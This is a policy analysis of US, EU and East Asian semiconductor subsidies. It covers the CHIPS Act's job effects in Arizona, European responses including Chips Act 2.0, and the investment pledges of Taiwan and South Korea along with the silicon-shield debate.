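In *Where the CHIPS Fall*, Wu and Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, studied Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix and the Arizona fabs of TSMC and Intel. They compared it with a weighted mix of counties whose employment had followed a similar path before TSMC began building in 2021, excluding places with very large chip projects of their own. This method measures the fabs' effect on the county, but it cannot show whether the companies would have built them without subsidies.

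By 2025 Maricopa County had about 26,500 more jobs than the comparison predicted. About 14,900 were in construction and 11,600 in supplying industries, mostly wholesale trade and technical services. Chip manufacturing employed about 1,300 fewer people than predicted. TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people, but Intel had been cutting staff.

Wu and Liu divide the $14.5 billion in federal grants to the two companies by the 26,500 jobs, which gives about $550,000 per job. Adding $11.2 billion in tax credits brings the cost per job to nearly $1 million. Earlier studies of government stimulus spending found costs of $22,000 to $125,000 per job.

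The actual cost of the Arizona jobs so far is probably somewhat lower. The $14.5 billion includes Intel's whole grant, part of which was for Ohio and Oregon. The tax figure is also based on a 35% credit, although TSMC's first fab opened while the rate was 25%. And the grants cover fabs that have not been built yet, so the cost per job should fall as they open. But more than half of the jobs are in construction and will end when the fabs are finished.

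Wu and Liu, like Erten and colleagues, answer complaints about the cost by arguing that Congress's main aims were security and a reliable supply. Chip factories are a poor way to create jobs, since American chipmakers invest about $100,000 a year per employee in buildings and machines, compared with $16,000 in manufacturing as a whole.

Politicians have promoted the fabs as a source of jobs. In December 2026 the White House said TSMC's project would create more than 100,000 direct jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). TSMC expects 6,000 jobs from its first three fabs, which it planned to build for $65 billion. At the same rate, the full $265 billion project would create about 24,000 permanent jobs.

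### Is it still expensive to make chips in Arizona?

Estimates of the extra cost of American production range from under 10% to around 50%. TSMC does not publish the difference, but it has said it expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by two to four percentage points over several years. Its prices depend partly on where it makes the chips, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026). Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost the company 5% to 20% more.

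A large percentage gap in production costs can lead to a much smaller one in prices because TSMC's margins are high. Its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, so a wafer that sells for $20,000 costs roughly $6,700 to make. If production in Arizona costs 30% more, the difference is about $2,000, or 10% of the price. A wafer holds enough processors for very roughly 25 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. Making the processors in Arizona would add about $80 to the cost of each accelerator.

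Cost is therefore a weak obstacle to making AI processors in the United States, at least while AI companies are this eager to buy. It matters more for memory and older chips, which usually sell at lower margins, and it would matter more for all chips if demand fell.

### How much of the world's production will move?

In May 2024 the SIA and the Boston Consulting Group forecast that the US share of world chipmaking capacity would rise from 10% in 2022 to 14% in 2032, compared with 8% without the CHIPS Act. For processors more advanced than 10 nanometres, they expected the share to rise from almost nothing to 28%. The forecast is now out of date. Intel and Micron have since postponed their fabs, which would lower the US share, and TSMC has quadrupled its planned spending, which would raise it.

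A newer figure, from the City of Phoenix, covers only TSMC: about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona once it completes the fabs it has announced. If TSMC still had around 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication by then, its Arizona fabs would account for about 27% of the total, close to the SIA's forecast. But TSMC has not said when it will complete them all. The share will also depend on how fast it builds in Taiwan, where it plans 13 fabs and packaging plants over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026).

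The newest processes also reach Arizona later than Taiwan. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, almost five years before it plans to make them in Phoenix. A14, its next generation after 2 nanometres, is due in volume production in 2028, but TSMC has not said when Phoenix will get it. AMD has promised to use A14 there but hasn't named a product or a year. Buyers of the most advanced chips will therefore depend on Taiwan for years, even if every Arizona fab opens on time.

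### What AI chips still need from abroad

Advanced packaging is the most immediate gap. TSMC has had to send Blackwell processors made in Phoenix to Taiwan to mount them beside their memory. It applied for a permit for an Arizona packaging plant in January 2026 and has started early construction, but it has not said when the plant will open. Amkor's Arizona plant is due in 2028. Intel packages advanced chips in New Mexico, but switching to Intel would mean reworking the product. For now, a blockade of Taiwan would cut off the supply of finished Blackwells even though an American fab can make their processors.

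High-bandwidth memory production will take longer to bring home. SK hynix's plant in Indiana will stack and package memory chips that the company makes in South Korea. Micron plans to make memory in New York from 2030 and in Idaho some years earlier, and in 2025 it promised to also package high-bandwidth memory in the United States. The act's grants for memory could eventually reduce dependence on Korea, but they have not eased the present shortage.

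The fabs also need chemicals, gases and machine parts. Arizona's imports of chemicals, metal products and machinery from Taiwan rose after 2021 relative to those of other states. Wu and Liu think this is because TSMC kept buying from its established suppliers. Specialised suppliers move only when local production is large enough to pay for a new plant. Several have committed to building near Phoenix, but their projects were still at an early stage at the end of 2025. When Erten and colleagues wrote their paper, the Commerce Department had not finalised any awards in its separate competition for materials and equipment plants.

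The supply of older chips may become a bigger problem than it was when Congress passed the CHIPS Act. The Congressional Research Service says TSMC reportedly plans to make fewer of them so that it can make more advanced chips, and that other large chipmakers have signalled similar plans. Cars, weapons and AI servers need older chips, but little of the act's money went to them.

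## What has US chip policy done to Europe, and how is Europe answering?

European governments complained loudly about American subsidies in 2022 and 2023, but mostly about those for electric cars, batteries and solar panels. It is hard to name a chip factory that Europe lost because of the CHIPS Act. The usual example is Intel's cancelled fab in Magdeburg, Germany, but Intel had other reasons to cancel it. The EU passed its own Chips Act in 2023. Companies and governments have since committed more money than it called for, yet Europe's share of the industry has barely changed. In June 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a replacement for the 2023 act.

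### An argument about a different law

Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA), a climate and health law, on 16 August 2022, a week after the CHIPS Act. It gave American buyers a tax credit of up to $7,500 for electric cars assembled in North America. Half of the credit also depended on making the battery's components in North America, and the other half on getting its minerals from the United States or a country with a US free trade agreement, which the EU did not have. A Volkswagen model could qualify if it was built in Tennessee but not if it was built in Germany. Developers of wind and solar farms received a bonus for using American steel and parts.

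These local-content rules harm foreign producers more than a subsidy for building a factory does. A factory subsidy lowers the cost of producing in one place but does not change the terms on which imports compete there, whereas a local-content rule puts every import at a disadvantage. World Trade Organization rules prohibit subsidies that depend on using domestic goods instead of imported ones, but they allow factory subsidies unless another country can show that it has suffered harm.

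The CHIPS Act does not reward anyone for buying American chips, and European companies can apply for its grants, as Bosch did. The EU was also in a weak position to object because the Commission had proposed its own chip subsidies in February 2022, six months before Biden signed the American law.

There is better evidence that the IRA drew investment away. In early 2023 Volkswagen put a planned battery plant in eastern Europe on hold while it assessed the subsidies available in North America. Meyer Burger, a Swiss solar company, closed its German module factory in 2024 to concentrate on the United States, although cheap Chinese panels had already made the German factory unprofitable. In March 2023 the Commission began allowing EU governments to match foreign subsidies for clean-technology plants that might otherwise go elsewhere. Germany was the first to use the rule, with €902 million for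 a factory that Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that went bankrupt in 2025, might have built in the United States.

Most of the grounds for the dispute then disappeared. The US Treasury had already let leased European cars qualify through a separate credit, and Congress ended the car credits, the subsidy Europeans resented most, for cars bought after 30 September 2025. The same law raised the chip tax credit, which Europeans had largely tolerated, to 35%.

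### Why did Intel leave Magdeburg?

In March 2022 Intel announced plans to build two fabs in Magdeburg for €17 billion. By June 2023 the plan had grown to €30 billion, and the German government had raised its aid offer from €6.8 billion to €9.9 billion. In September 2024 Intel postponed the project by about two years, and in July 2025 it cancelled the project along with an assembly and testing plant near Wrocław in Poland.

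Intel lost almost $19 billion in 2024, and its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told employees that the company had invested too much too soon, without enough demand. American grants do not appear to have drawn the work away from Magdeburg, because Intel slowed construction in Ohio at the same time. A lack of subsidy does not explain Intel's decision to drop the Magdeburg plant either, since Germany had offered to pay about a third of the cost.

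When Intel had to cut spending, its planned fab in Magdeburg was probably cheaper to give up than its American projects. From November 2024 Intel stood to lose its CHIPS award if it abandoned the American projects. It had no such money at stake in Magdeburg, because the European Commission had not approved the German aid and Germany had not paid any.

Wolfspeed, the power-chip maker, is a slightly better example of diversion. In early 2023 it announced a plant costing about €3 billion at Ensdorf in western Germany, with the car-parts maker ZF as a partner. The project collapsed in October 2024, the same month Wolfspeed signed its preliminary memorandum for CHIPS money to support its plants in New York and North Carolina. The company was short of cash and chose to finish its American factories. But sales of electric cars, its main market, had fallen well short of forecasts, so it might have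 dropped the German plant anyway.

Bosch offers the most direct evidence that American money attracted European investment. When it bought a chip factory in California in 2023, it said that how much it spent there would depend heavily on CHIPS Act funding. It did not close a European plant to do this, and it was also investing in Dresden.

### Why did TSMC come to Dresden?

TSMC chose Dresden for a fab in August 2023, while it was building in Arizona and negotiating with the US Commerce Department for a grant. It owns 70% of the joint venture, called ESMC, and three European chipmakers, Bosch, Infineon and NXP, own 10% each. The fab is to start production by the end of 2027 and eventually process 40,000 wafers a month at 12 to 28 nanometres. Its chips will mostly go into cars and industrial machines, and it will not make AI accelerators.

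Germany is contributing €5 billion to the TSMC-led fab in Dresden, about half of its cost. In Arizona, TSMC's federal grant and tax credit came to roughly 35% of eligible spending when it signed its US contract in 2024. Germany is therefore paying a larger share for a fab that will use much older processes. The subsidy is expensive, but it shows that Europe can compete with American subsidies for a particular factory if a government wants it enough.

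| Project | Company | Planned investment | Public aid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magdeburg, Germany | Intel | €30 billion | €9.9 billion offered | Cancelled in July 2025 |
| Ensdorf, Germany | Wolfspeed and ZF | About €3 billion | None approved | Abandoned in 2024 |
| Dresden, Germany | TSMC, Bosch, Infineon, NXP | Over €10 billion | €5 billion | Production planned by end of 2027 |
| Rožnov, Czechia | onsemi | Up to $2 billion | €450 million | Aid approved in 2025 |

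The fourth company in the table, onsemi, is American and could have put its new silicon-carbide plant in the United States, but it already had a factory and engineers in Rožnov.

The Dresden fab's European shareholders are also its likely customers, and they need the kind of chip it will make. Intel, by contrast, planned to make advanced processors in Magdeburg for outside customers it had not yet found. This difference matters for the EU's new plans, which include another advanced fab without an obvious customer.

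### What did the EU Chips Act achieve?

The EU Chips Act came into force on 21 September 2023. Its sponsors wanted to mobilise €43 billion of public and private investment by 2030 and to double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20%. The act's three parts cover research and development, support for factories, and monitoring of shortages.

EU countries normally need the Commission's permission to subsidise individual companies. For chips, the Commission agreed to approve aid for "first of a kind" factories, meaning those that brought to Europe a process or product that no factory there offered. National governments paid the aid, so countries with large budgets could do far more than the others. The EU's own budget was to provide only about €3.3 billion, a third of what Germany alone offered Intel, which left Brussels little money to start projects itself.

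On paper, Europe has met its investment target. The European Commission counts over €52 billion of public and private money committed to factories in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply* gives a narrower total of over €33 billion, which covers the first-of-a-kind projects for which it has approved aid.

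Europe's target of a 20% market share by 2030 is out of reach. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, reported in April 2025 that Europe would have to roughly quadruple its production capacity by then to meet it. Before Intel postponed its Magdeburg plant, the Commission forecast that Europe's share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to only 11.7% in 2030. The auditors also found that the Commission controlled only about 5% of the €86 billion it expected the act to mobilise. By comparison, the leading chipmakers had budgeted €405 billion for investment between 2020 and 2023.

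The Commission now puts the EU's share at under 10%. According to a footnote in its proposal, this figure counts the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU, along the whole chain from design software to packaging. It therefore excludes Intel's fab in Ireland, the most advanced in the EU. TSMC's fab in Dresden will add little to it, although the fab will make European carmakers' chip supply more secure.

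The AI boom also makes Europe's market-share target harder to reach. The industry forecast in European Parliament Research's briefing is that world chip sales will grow by 90% in 2026, from $796 billion to $1.51 trillion. AI components are expected to make up over 70% of the market by 2030. If European companies' sales stayed flat while the market grew that fast, a 10% share would fall to about 5% in a year. Europe could build every fab it has planned to make chips for cars and machines and still lose share, because the growth is in accelerators and memory that it does not make.

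According to the Commission's own evaluation, the European Chips Act quickly produced research facilities, including five pilot lines, where companies can test new processes before building a full factory. All five were working to some extent by May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026). But few of the results have reached mass production. One part of the fund for start-ups spent its budget in two years, and nobody used a special legal form that the act created for chip consortia. The evaluation also concludes that the loss or delay of large projects shows sovereignty "has not yet materially improved".

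All 27 EU governments had asked for a stronger act by then. In September 2025, their ministers signed a joint declaration that Evertiq's *EU member states push for stronger Chips Act 2.0* (2025) describes as a call to reduce vulnerabilities and strengthen technological leadership.

### Chips Act 2.0

The Commission proposed Chips Act 2.0 on 3 June 2026 as part of a package meant to reduce dependence on foreign chips, cloud computing and AI (Evertiq, *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act*, 2026). The Commission calls this aim technological sovereignty, the ability to act without depending on foreign suppliers who could cut Europe off. The new act would keep the three pillars of the old one. The main changes are that the EU could sponsor large projects itself and would try to create buyers for European chips, not just factories.

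The Commission could designate a project as strategic if it involved more than one EU country and reduced an important dependence on foreign suppliers. The Chips Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, national governments and companies that already funds chip research, would run the competitions for EU money. A project on several sites would need a single consortium. A project that won no EU money could still be designated strategic, which would bring faster permits and allow national aid. In return, its owners would have to share supply-chain information and accept priority orders in a crisis.

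The project at the top of the list is a foundry open to outside customers. It would be the first plant in the EU to combine leading-edge fabrication with advanced packaging, and the Commission intends it to make AI chips, among other products. Pilot production "could be envisaged" between 2030 and 2033, with volume production later. By 2030 TSMC should have been making 2-nanometre chips for about five years, so the European plant would start at least one generation behind unless it went straight to a newer process.

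The Commission considered and rejected a cheaper option, in which the EU would have improved research, skills and investment conditions and relied on foreign companies to bring leading-edge fabs to Europe. The United States took a similar approach with TSMC and Samsung, but spent much more. It is the only approach that has produced a new leading-edge foundry in a Western country on roughly the planned schedule. The Commission prefers to help create technology "made in Europe", but a European consortium would probably have to license a process from TSMC, Samsung or Intel, or develop one from research at imec, a Belgian institute that hosts the most advanced of the pilot lines. The proposal leaves room for compromise by letting foreign companies take part where the EU judges it safe.

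The first-of-a-kind rule would explicitly cover specialty materials, manufacturing equipment, circuit boards, packaging and some design work. A factory similar to an existing one could also qualify if Europe needed it to reduce dependence on imports, so a second plant for ordinary car chips might become eligible. National authorities would have 12 months to decide on permits.

The Commission estimates that permits and design take 7.5 months longer for an advanced fab in the EU than in competing countries, and that each year of delay adds 5% to the cost. Closing that gap would save 3.125% (7.5 ÷ 12 × 5%), or €625 million on a €20 billion fab. That is worthwhile but much smaller than the €5 billion Germany is paying in Dresden.

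**Public purchasing.** Public bodies buying equipment for critical infrastructure, such as power grids or hospitals, could ask bidders where its chips come from. Bidders would submit a "security of supply" declaration listing the companies involved, the diversity of suppliers and any plan to buy from two sources. The buyer could weigh the declaration alongside price. Asking for declarations would be voluntary at first, but if the Commission found that its recommendations were not reducing the risks, it could order particular authorities to demand them for particular products.

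The Commission could go further in sectors it considers especially exposed, such as cars, data centres and industrial automation. If advice failed, it could require companies to buy from two sources or build up stocks. In a shortage like that of 2021, this would help carmakers more than a leading-edge foundry would. But it would cost carmakers money every year, so they may resist it.

**Crisis tools.** EU governments can declare a semiconductor crisis for up to 12 months if a serious shortage threatens critical sectors such as health care or defence. The Commission may then use three powers:

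- It can demand information from companies about their production and stocks.
- It can order subsidised factories to serve critical customers first, at a fair price, even if they break other contracts.
- It can buy chips on behalf of several countries, so that they do not bid against one another.

The EU's emergency powers over chip supplies date from 2023. The new measures apply before a crisis. The Commission would pay about €70 million towards a platform where companies pool supply-chain data, with each company seeing only its own data and anonymous totals. After an alert, the Commission could question companies that had not joined. In late 2025, a dispute over the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia interrupted supplies to European carmakers, but EU governments did not declare a crisis. Earlier warning may therefore be more useful than emergency powers that ministers hesitate to use.

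An order to serve critical customers can redirect only chips that European factories are able to make. Hospitals and carmakers could benefit, but a European AI company that lost its supply of accelerators would not, at least until the new foundry opened.

### Who will pay for it?

The proposal comes with almost no money, just the €70 million for the data platform and some extra staff. The Commission says it can request budgets for the research programme and strategic projects only later, because EU governments and the European Parliament are still negotiating the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034.

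Most of the EU's contribution would come from a planned European Competitiveness Fund. According to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief April 2026* (2026), Parliament's draft report on the fund would cut the total for digital technology and mention chips only in a €15 billion allocation for technology infrastructure. That sum would have to cover chips and other technologies for seven years. The whole €15 billion would not pay for the €20 billion fab that the Commission uses as its example. National governments and companies would have to provide most of the money, as they do now.

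The Council, which represents the national governments, agreed on part of its position on the fund on 16 June. It stressed that chip funding needs to be predictable over the long term, according to SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026). The European Semiconductor Industry Association (ESIA) asks in its *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026) for chip money that nobody can divert to other uses. Its members would receive the money, but the request is reasonable, because a company will not commit to a fab that takes several years to build if the project depends on funding that might shrink.

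Parliament and the Council must both approve the act. Ministers debated it on 24 September, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council* (2026), and in Parliament it is with the committee for industry, research and energy. The Committee of the Regions, an advisory body of local and regional politicians, adopted an opinion on 2 December asking for simpler procedures. The budget negotiations could easily take longer than the act, so the EU might have a legal framework for a foundry before deciding whether to fund one.

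The Commission's own quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected the first version of the impact assessment in January 2026. Among other things, it wanted to know how much sovereignty the Commission was seeking for each type of chip. It accepted a revised version in March, with reservations about the risk of inefficient spending. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) found that the final version still had no operational objectives and only briefly covered how the plan fits with other EU policies. The unanswered question about sovereignty is the important one, because a government that wants enough advanced chips for its armed forces needs a much smaller plant than one that wants to supply its AI industry.

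### Who will buy the chips?

Intel has found in Ohio that a foundry needs customers even more than subsidies. The companies that Commission officials consulted listed weak demand from European cloud and AI companies among the main obstacles to a European AI chip industry. Technology Industries of Finland, a business association, approves of the proposed framework but says its success depends on where the money goes and who decides, according to Evertiq's *Europe’s Chips Act 2.0 must start with demand* (2026).

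The Commission hopes that a companion law in the June package, the Cloud and AI Development Act, will create much of the demand by encouraging new data centres. The EU also plans up to five "AI gigafactories", very large data centres with around 100,000 advanced processors each. At roughly 25 accelerators per wafer, all five would need only about 20,000 wafers, which a modest fab can make in a month.

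Cloud companies would add to that demand, and data centres replace their processors every few years. Cars and telecoms networks will also need more advanced chips in time. But a leading-edge foundry in Europe would still depend on orders from bulk buyers such as Apple, Nvidia and AMD, American companies that TSMC already supplies from Taiwan and Arizona. These companies might pay for a third location as insurance, or European governments might pay them to use it, but the proposal's budget covers neither.

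Europe also has few AI chip designers whose orders could fill the foundry. The EU is trying to change that by funding chip design start-ups, according to Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026). Design is a sensible place to spend a limited budget, because it needs no fab and is where Nvidia makes its profit. A successful European designer would probably still have TSMC make its chips at first.

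### American chips and Dutch machines

New European data centres will run mainly on American chips until at least the 2030s. In the joint trade statement of August 2025, which also capped US duties on European chips at 15%, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. That is roughly sixty times what the EU is putting into its own chip designers. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, it would buy about a million accelerators, twice as many as the five gigafactories would hold.

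The pledge is less binding than it sounds because the statement sets no deadline for the chip purchases and the Commission does not buy data-centre chips on that scale. Private companies do, and they would have bought many of them anyway. The EU's main commitment may be to work towards security rules in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States promised to make chip exports easier once those rules were in place. In May 2026 the EU institutions settled on what SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief May 2026* (2026) calls a "more defensive compromise" over the trade deal.

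In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration gave Europeans a reason to worry about access to advanced AI chips by announcing a rule that would limit how many most countries could import. The rule would have treated parts of the EU's single market differently, exempting ten member states but not the other 17, which included Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

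ASML gives Europe something to bargain with, because every maker of advanced chips needs its extreme ultraviolet machines. A 2023 law against economic coercion lets the EU restrict exports in response to foreign pressure, and these machines would be an obvious candidate.

The threat would be hard to carry out. Washington could retaliate by cutting off the machines' American parts. Many of the machines go to Taiwan and South Korea, so withholding them would hurt the companies that make Europe's advanced chips. It would also work slowly, because machines already in the fabs would keep running while they had spare parts. An American halt to accelerator sales would also leave existing European data centres running, but it would stop new ones at once, in a market where a year's delay matters a great deal.

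ASML is therefore more useful to Europe as a deterrent to excessive US pressure than as a weapon. The Commission seems to agree, since its new proposal repeatedly aims to increase Europe's "indispensability". Investing in lithography, materials and power chips, where other countries already need European suppliers, would do that more cheaply than building a foundry to compete with TSMC.

### Is it aimed at China or the United States?

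The proposal's purchasing rules are aimed mainly at China. A bidder can improve its declaration by using suppliers that count as "domestic", which covers companies from any country that has a free trade agreement or chip partnership with the EU, or that belongs to the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan belong to that agreement, but China does not. Nvidia would therefore count as domestic, while Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands but has a Chinese owner, probably would not.

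This is very different from the local-content rules that angered Europeans in 2022. It leaves American suppliers on nearly equal terms with European ones, although public buyers may also give credit for design or manufacturing in the EU. It is also consistent with the EU's decision to sign Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on AI supply chains.

Other provisions make more sense as protection against Washington. Companies in the EU would have to tell the Commission if a foreign government ordered them to put its customers first, and the Commission could respond with an order of its own. The US government has had the power to issue priority orders since the Defense Production Act of 1950. The new data platform could not be used to answer requests from foreign governments. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers around the world for this kind of information. The Commission also wants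 factories with first-of-a-kind status to be free of foreign obligations that limit their right to re-export their products. That will be difficult as long as advanced fabs use American software and machines.

The foundry is a hedge against both China and the United States. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would cut off most of Europe's advanced chips, and an American export rule could cut off its accelerators.

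The generous definition of "domestic" also has an exception that could apply to the United States. If a country breaks trade rules, the EU can suspend the market access it has granted, and the Commission wants the definition to reflect such a suspension. American chip companies could therefore lose their domestic status in a serious trade dispute. Public buyers would then have a reason to avoid Nvidia, but they would have few other suppliers for AI data centres.

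## What have Taiwan, South Korea and Japan given and gained?

Since 2025, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have promised to put about $1.15 trillion into the United States. Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion, South Korea $350 billion and Japan $550 billion. In return, all three got lower tariffs but no new American defence guarantee. Taiwanese companies will own the factories they build, whereas Japan and South Korea agreed to finance projects that the US president chooses.

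### Taiwan: from $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab on 15 May 2020. On the same day the US Commerce Department moved to stop foundries from using American equipment to make chips for Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers. TSMC also announced later increases in its Arizona investment at politically useful moments.

| Date | Planned total | What TSMC added | Political setting |
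|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab | New US limits on sales to Huawei |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | A second fab | Biden visited the site, four months after signing the CHIPS Act |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | A third fab | Preliminary memorandum for a CHIPS Act grant |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three fabs, two packaging plants, a research centre | Trump was threatening chip tariffs |
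| July 2026 | $265 billion | Four more plants | Six months after the US–Taiwan trade agreement |

These decisions were not purely political despite their timing, since TSMC's American customers were also asking for more chips. But the company has learned to present them for political benefit. The dispute over whether its Arizona total is $265 billion or $365 billion began when its chairman, C.C. Wei, spoke of an additional $100 billion at the groundbreaking in December 2026. According to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), he meant the increase already announced in July. Repeating an announcement has little downside for a company, and it helps if the president who is threatening tariffs counts the money as new.

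Under the trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI projects, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee at least another $250 billion of credit so that suppliers can follow TSMC abroad. The guarantees cost the government money only if borrowers fail to repay. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick counted the $100 billion that TSMC had promised in March 2025 towards the companies' total. If the July increase counts too, TSMC alone has promised $200 billion of the $250 billion.

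Lutnick said he wanted to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's chief negotiator, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, answered that this was impossible, because the island's network of suppliers had taken decades to grow.

### Keeping the newest process at home

Taiwanese companies need government approval for large investments abroad, and the government uses this power to keep TSMC's best technology on the island. Under a rule that officials call N-2, a chipmaker may use a process overseas only if it is at least two generations older than the newest one in Taiwan. Until 2025, officials spoke of a one-generation gap.

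The stricter rule would have blocked TSMC's first Phoenix fab when it opened. TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips there in late 2024, when its newest process in volume production in Taiwan was 3 nanometres, one generation ahead. The second fab will make 3-nanometre chips from 2027. Taiwan has been making 2-nanometre chips since late 2025, so the second fab complies only if officials count A16, an improved version of the 2-nanometre process, as a separate generation.

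The government can therefore tighten or relax the rule by changing how it counts. TSMC would probably keep its newest processes in Taiwan for several years anyway, because the engineers who develop them work there. The rule matters more as a reply to Washington, because TSMC's managers can say the decision is not theirs.

### Do chip factories protect Taiwan?

Many Taiwanese worry that TSMC is weakening the island's protection by moving production abroad. In 2000 the journalist Craig Addison argued that a "silicon shield" deterred China from attacking. The idea is that China would hold back because a war would cut off chips its own industry needs, and that the United States would defend Taiwan because its economy needs them too.

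The claim about China is the weaker of the two. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the island's chip industry, and Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that chips would neither cause an invasion nor prevent one. American policy also led TSMC to stop making the most advanced AI processors for Chinese customers in November 2024, so a war would now cut China off from less of the technology it wants most.

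Some American commentators worry instead that China might invade to seize the fabs. Liu answered that an invader could not run them, because they need a constant supply of parts, chemicals and software from the United States, Europe and Japan. Two American academics went further, proposing in a US Army journal in 2021 that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own fabs if China invaded. The threat would be hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin the economy Taiwan was defending.

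There is better evidence that chips affect American willingness to fight for Taiwan. Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican presidential candidate, said in 2023 that the United States should defend Taiwan firmly only until America no longer depended on the island's chips. If many American politicians think that way, every fab in Arizona makes Taiwan a little less safe. In September 2025 Lutnick made the opposite argument, saying that the United States could hardly protect Taiwan while Taiwan made nearly all of America's advanced chips. He proposed that each country make half, which Taiwan's government rejected.

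But the United States had reasons to defend Taiwan before TSMC mattered. It sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in 1996, when TSMC was nine years old and its chipmaking technology was well behind that of the industry's leaders. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025 mentions chips as one reason Taiwan is important but puts more weight on its location between Northeast and Southeast Asia.

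TSMC's Arizona fabs could eventually weaken Taiwan's silicon shield for AI in particular. TSMC plans to put about 30% of its newest capacity there, and American AI chip designers used only a small part of the world's advanced processor wafers in 2025. AI's share will have grown by the time the fabs are finished, but Arizona could perhaps still make most of the processors that American AI companies needed in a war. Those processors would also need American packaging and memory, which are unlikely to be plentiful before about 2030. The loss of Taiwan's chips would affect phones, computers and other products more than AI.

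US dependence on Taiwan's chips could also hurt Taiwan. If China blockaded the island while American companies relied on it for nearly all their advanced chips, a US president would be under great pressure to end the crisis quickly, perhaps by pushing Taipei to make concessions. A president with some supply at home could hold out longer. This effect is as speculative as the shield, but it suggests that moving a modest share of production, though not half of it, is less dangerous for Taiwan than the critics fear.

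### South Korea: building mostly at home

South Korean chipmakers have promised to invest far less in the United States than TSMC has. Samsung plans to spend $37 billion in Texas, and SK hynix $4 billion on a memory packaging plant in Indiana. The two companies would have to invest about six and a half times as much to match TSMC, according to an analysis cited in *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows* (Stan, 2026).

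For a while SK hynix seemed ready to close part of the gap. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two fabs in Marcy, New York, to make flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. Lee reported in the *Korea Times* that Solidigm has since dropped the plan because SK hynix could not get US licences to equip a Chinese plant whose sales would have helped to pay for the fabs. The planned investment was larger than all current Korean chip projects in the United States combined.

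In South Korea, Samsung and SK hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won ($299 billion) for a new chipmaking hub near Gwangju, in the southwest, where they plan four fabs. Their combined pledge is almost fifteen times what they plan to spend on their American projects. 박 reported that the government plans to contribute 6 trillion won over four years, less than 1% of the cost.

The tax system provides much more. A large company can deduct 20% of its spending on chip plants and equipment from its taxes, a rate that parliament raised from 15% in 2025. The American credit is higher, at 35%, but South Korea has other advantages. The companies already have their engineers, suppliers and other fabs there, and the state is promising the hub electricity, water and quick permits.

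### The $350 billion pledge

In 2025 South Korea agreed to invest $350 billion in the United States, and Washington lowered its general tariff on Korean goods from 25% to 15%. Of that sum, $150 billion is for shipbuilding, according to Yonhap's *1st US project under tariff pact nears finish line* (2026). The other $200 billion is for energy, chips and other strategic industries. Seoul worried that the dollar payments would weaken the won, so it negotiated a limit of $20 billion a year. At that pace the $200 billion would take at least ten years to pay, and payments would continue long after Trump leaves office in January 2029.

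South Korea made its first payment, of $2.4 billion, in autumn 2026, according to Ko's *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (2026). The money goes to a gas-fired power station in Encinal, Texas, that will supply AI data centres. The station is part of a $22.3 billion complex, one of three projects that Trump announced on 30 September, none of which is a chip factory. The other two are a framework for eight nuclear reactors, each of which still needs separate approval, and a review of whether South Korea should join a gas pipeline in Alaska, according to Jo's *Trump unveils 3 projects under Korea's $200b US investment plan* (2026).

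South Korea has pledged to invest $350 billion in the United States. Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan has said his main test for a project is whether South Korea will get its money back. Opposition lawmakers think the government is committing funds too quickly and with too little protection against cost overruns. The US may also impose new conditions on the pledge. *Seoul's $350B US investment pledge faces a second set of rules* (Lee, 2026) examines how the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections could affect it.

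### Seoul's campaign against chip tariffs

South Korea's main protection is the "no less favourable" clause in its trade agreement. When Lutnick confirmed on 2 September 2026 that a wider tariff was coming, Kim said that talks were continuing on the understanding that South Korea would not be disadvantaged (Yonhap, *Chip tariff talks with US based on understanding Korea won't be disadvantaged*, 2026). A day later, a presidential official acknowledged that the talks also covered chip investment in the United States (Kim and Jin, *South Korea says chip investments under discussion with US amid tariff concerns*, 2026).

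The promise is weak here. It protects Samsung and SK hynix from worse treatment than TSMC, but TSMC earned its treatment by building in Arizona. If Washington offers every company the same bargain, in which duty-free imports depend on American capacity, it can keep the promise and still charge the Korean companies higher tariffs. Lutnick had already called on both companies in July to build memory fabs in the United States.

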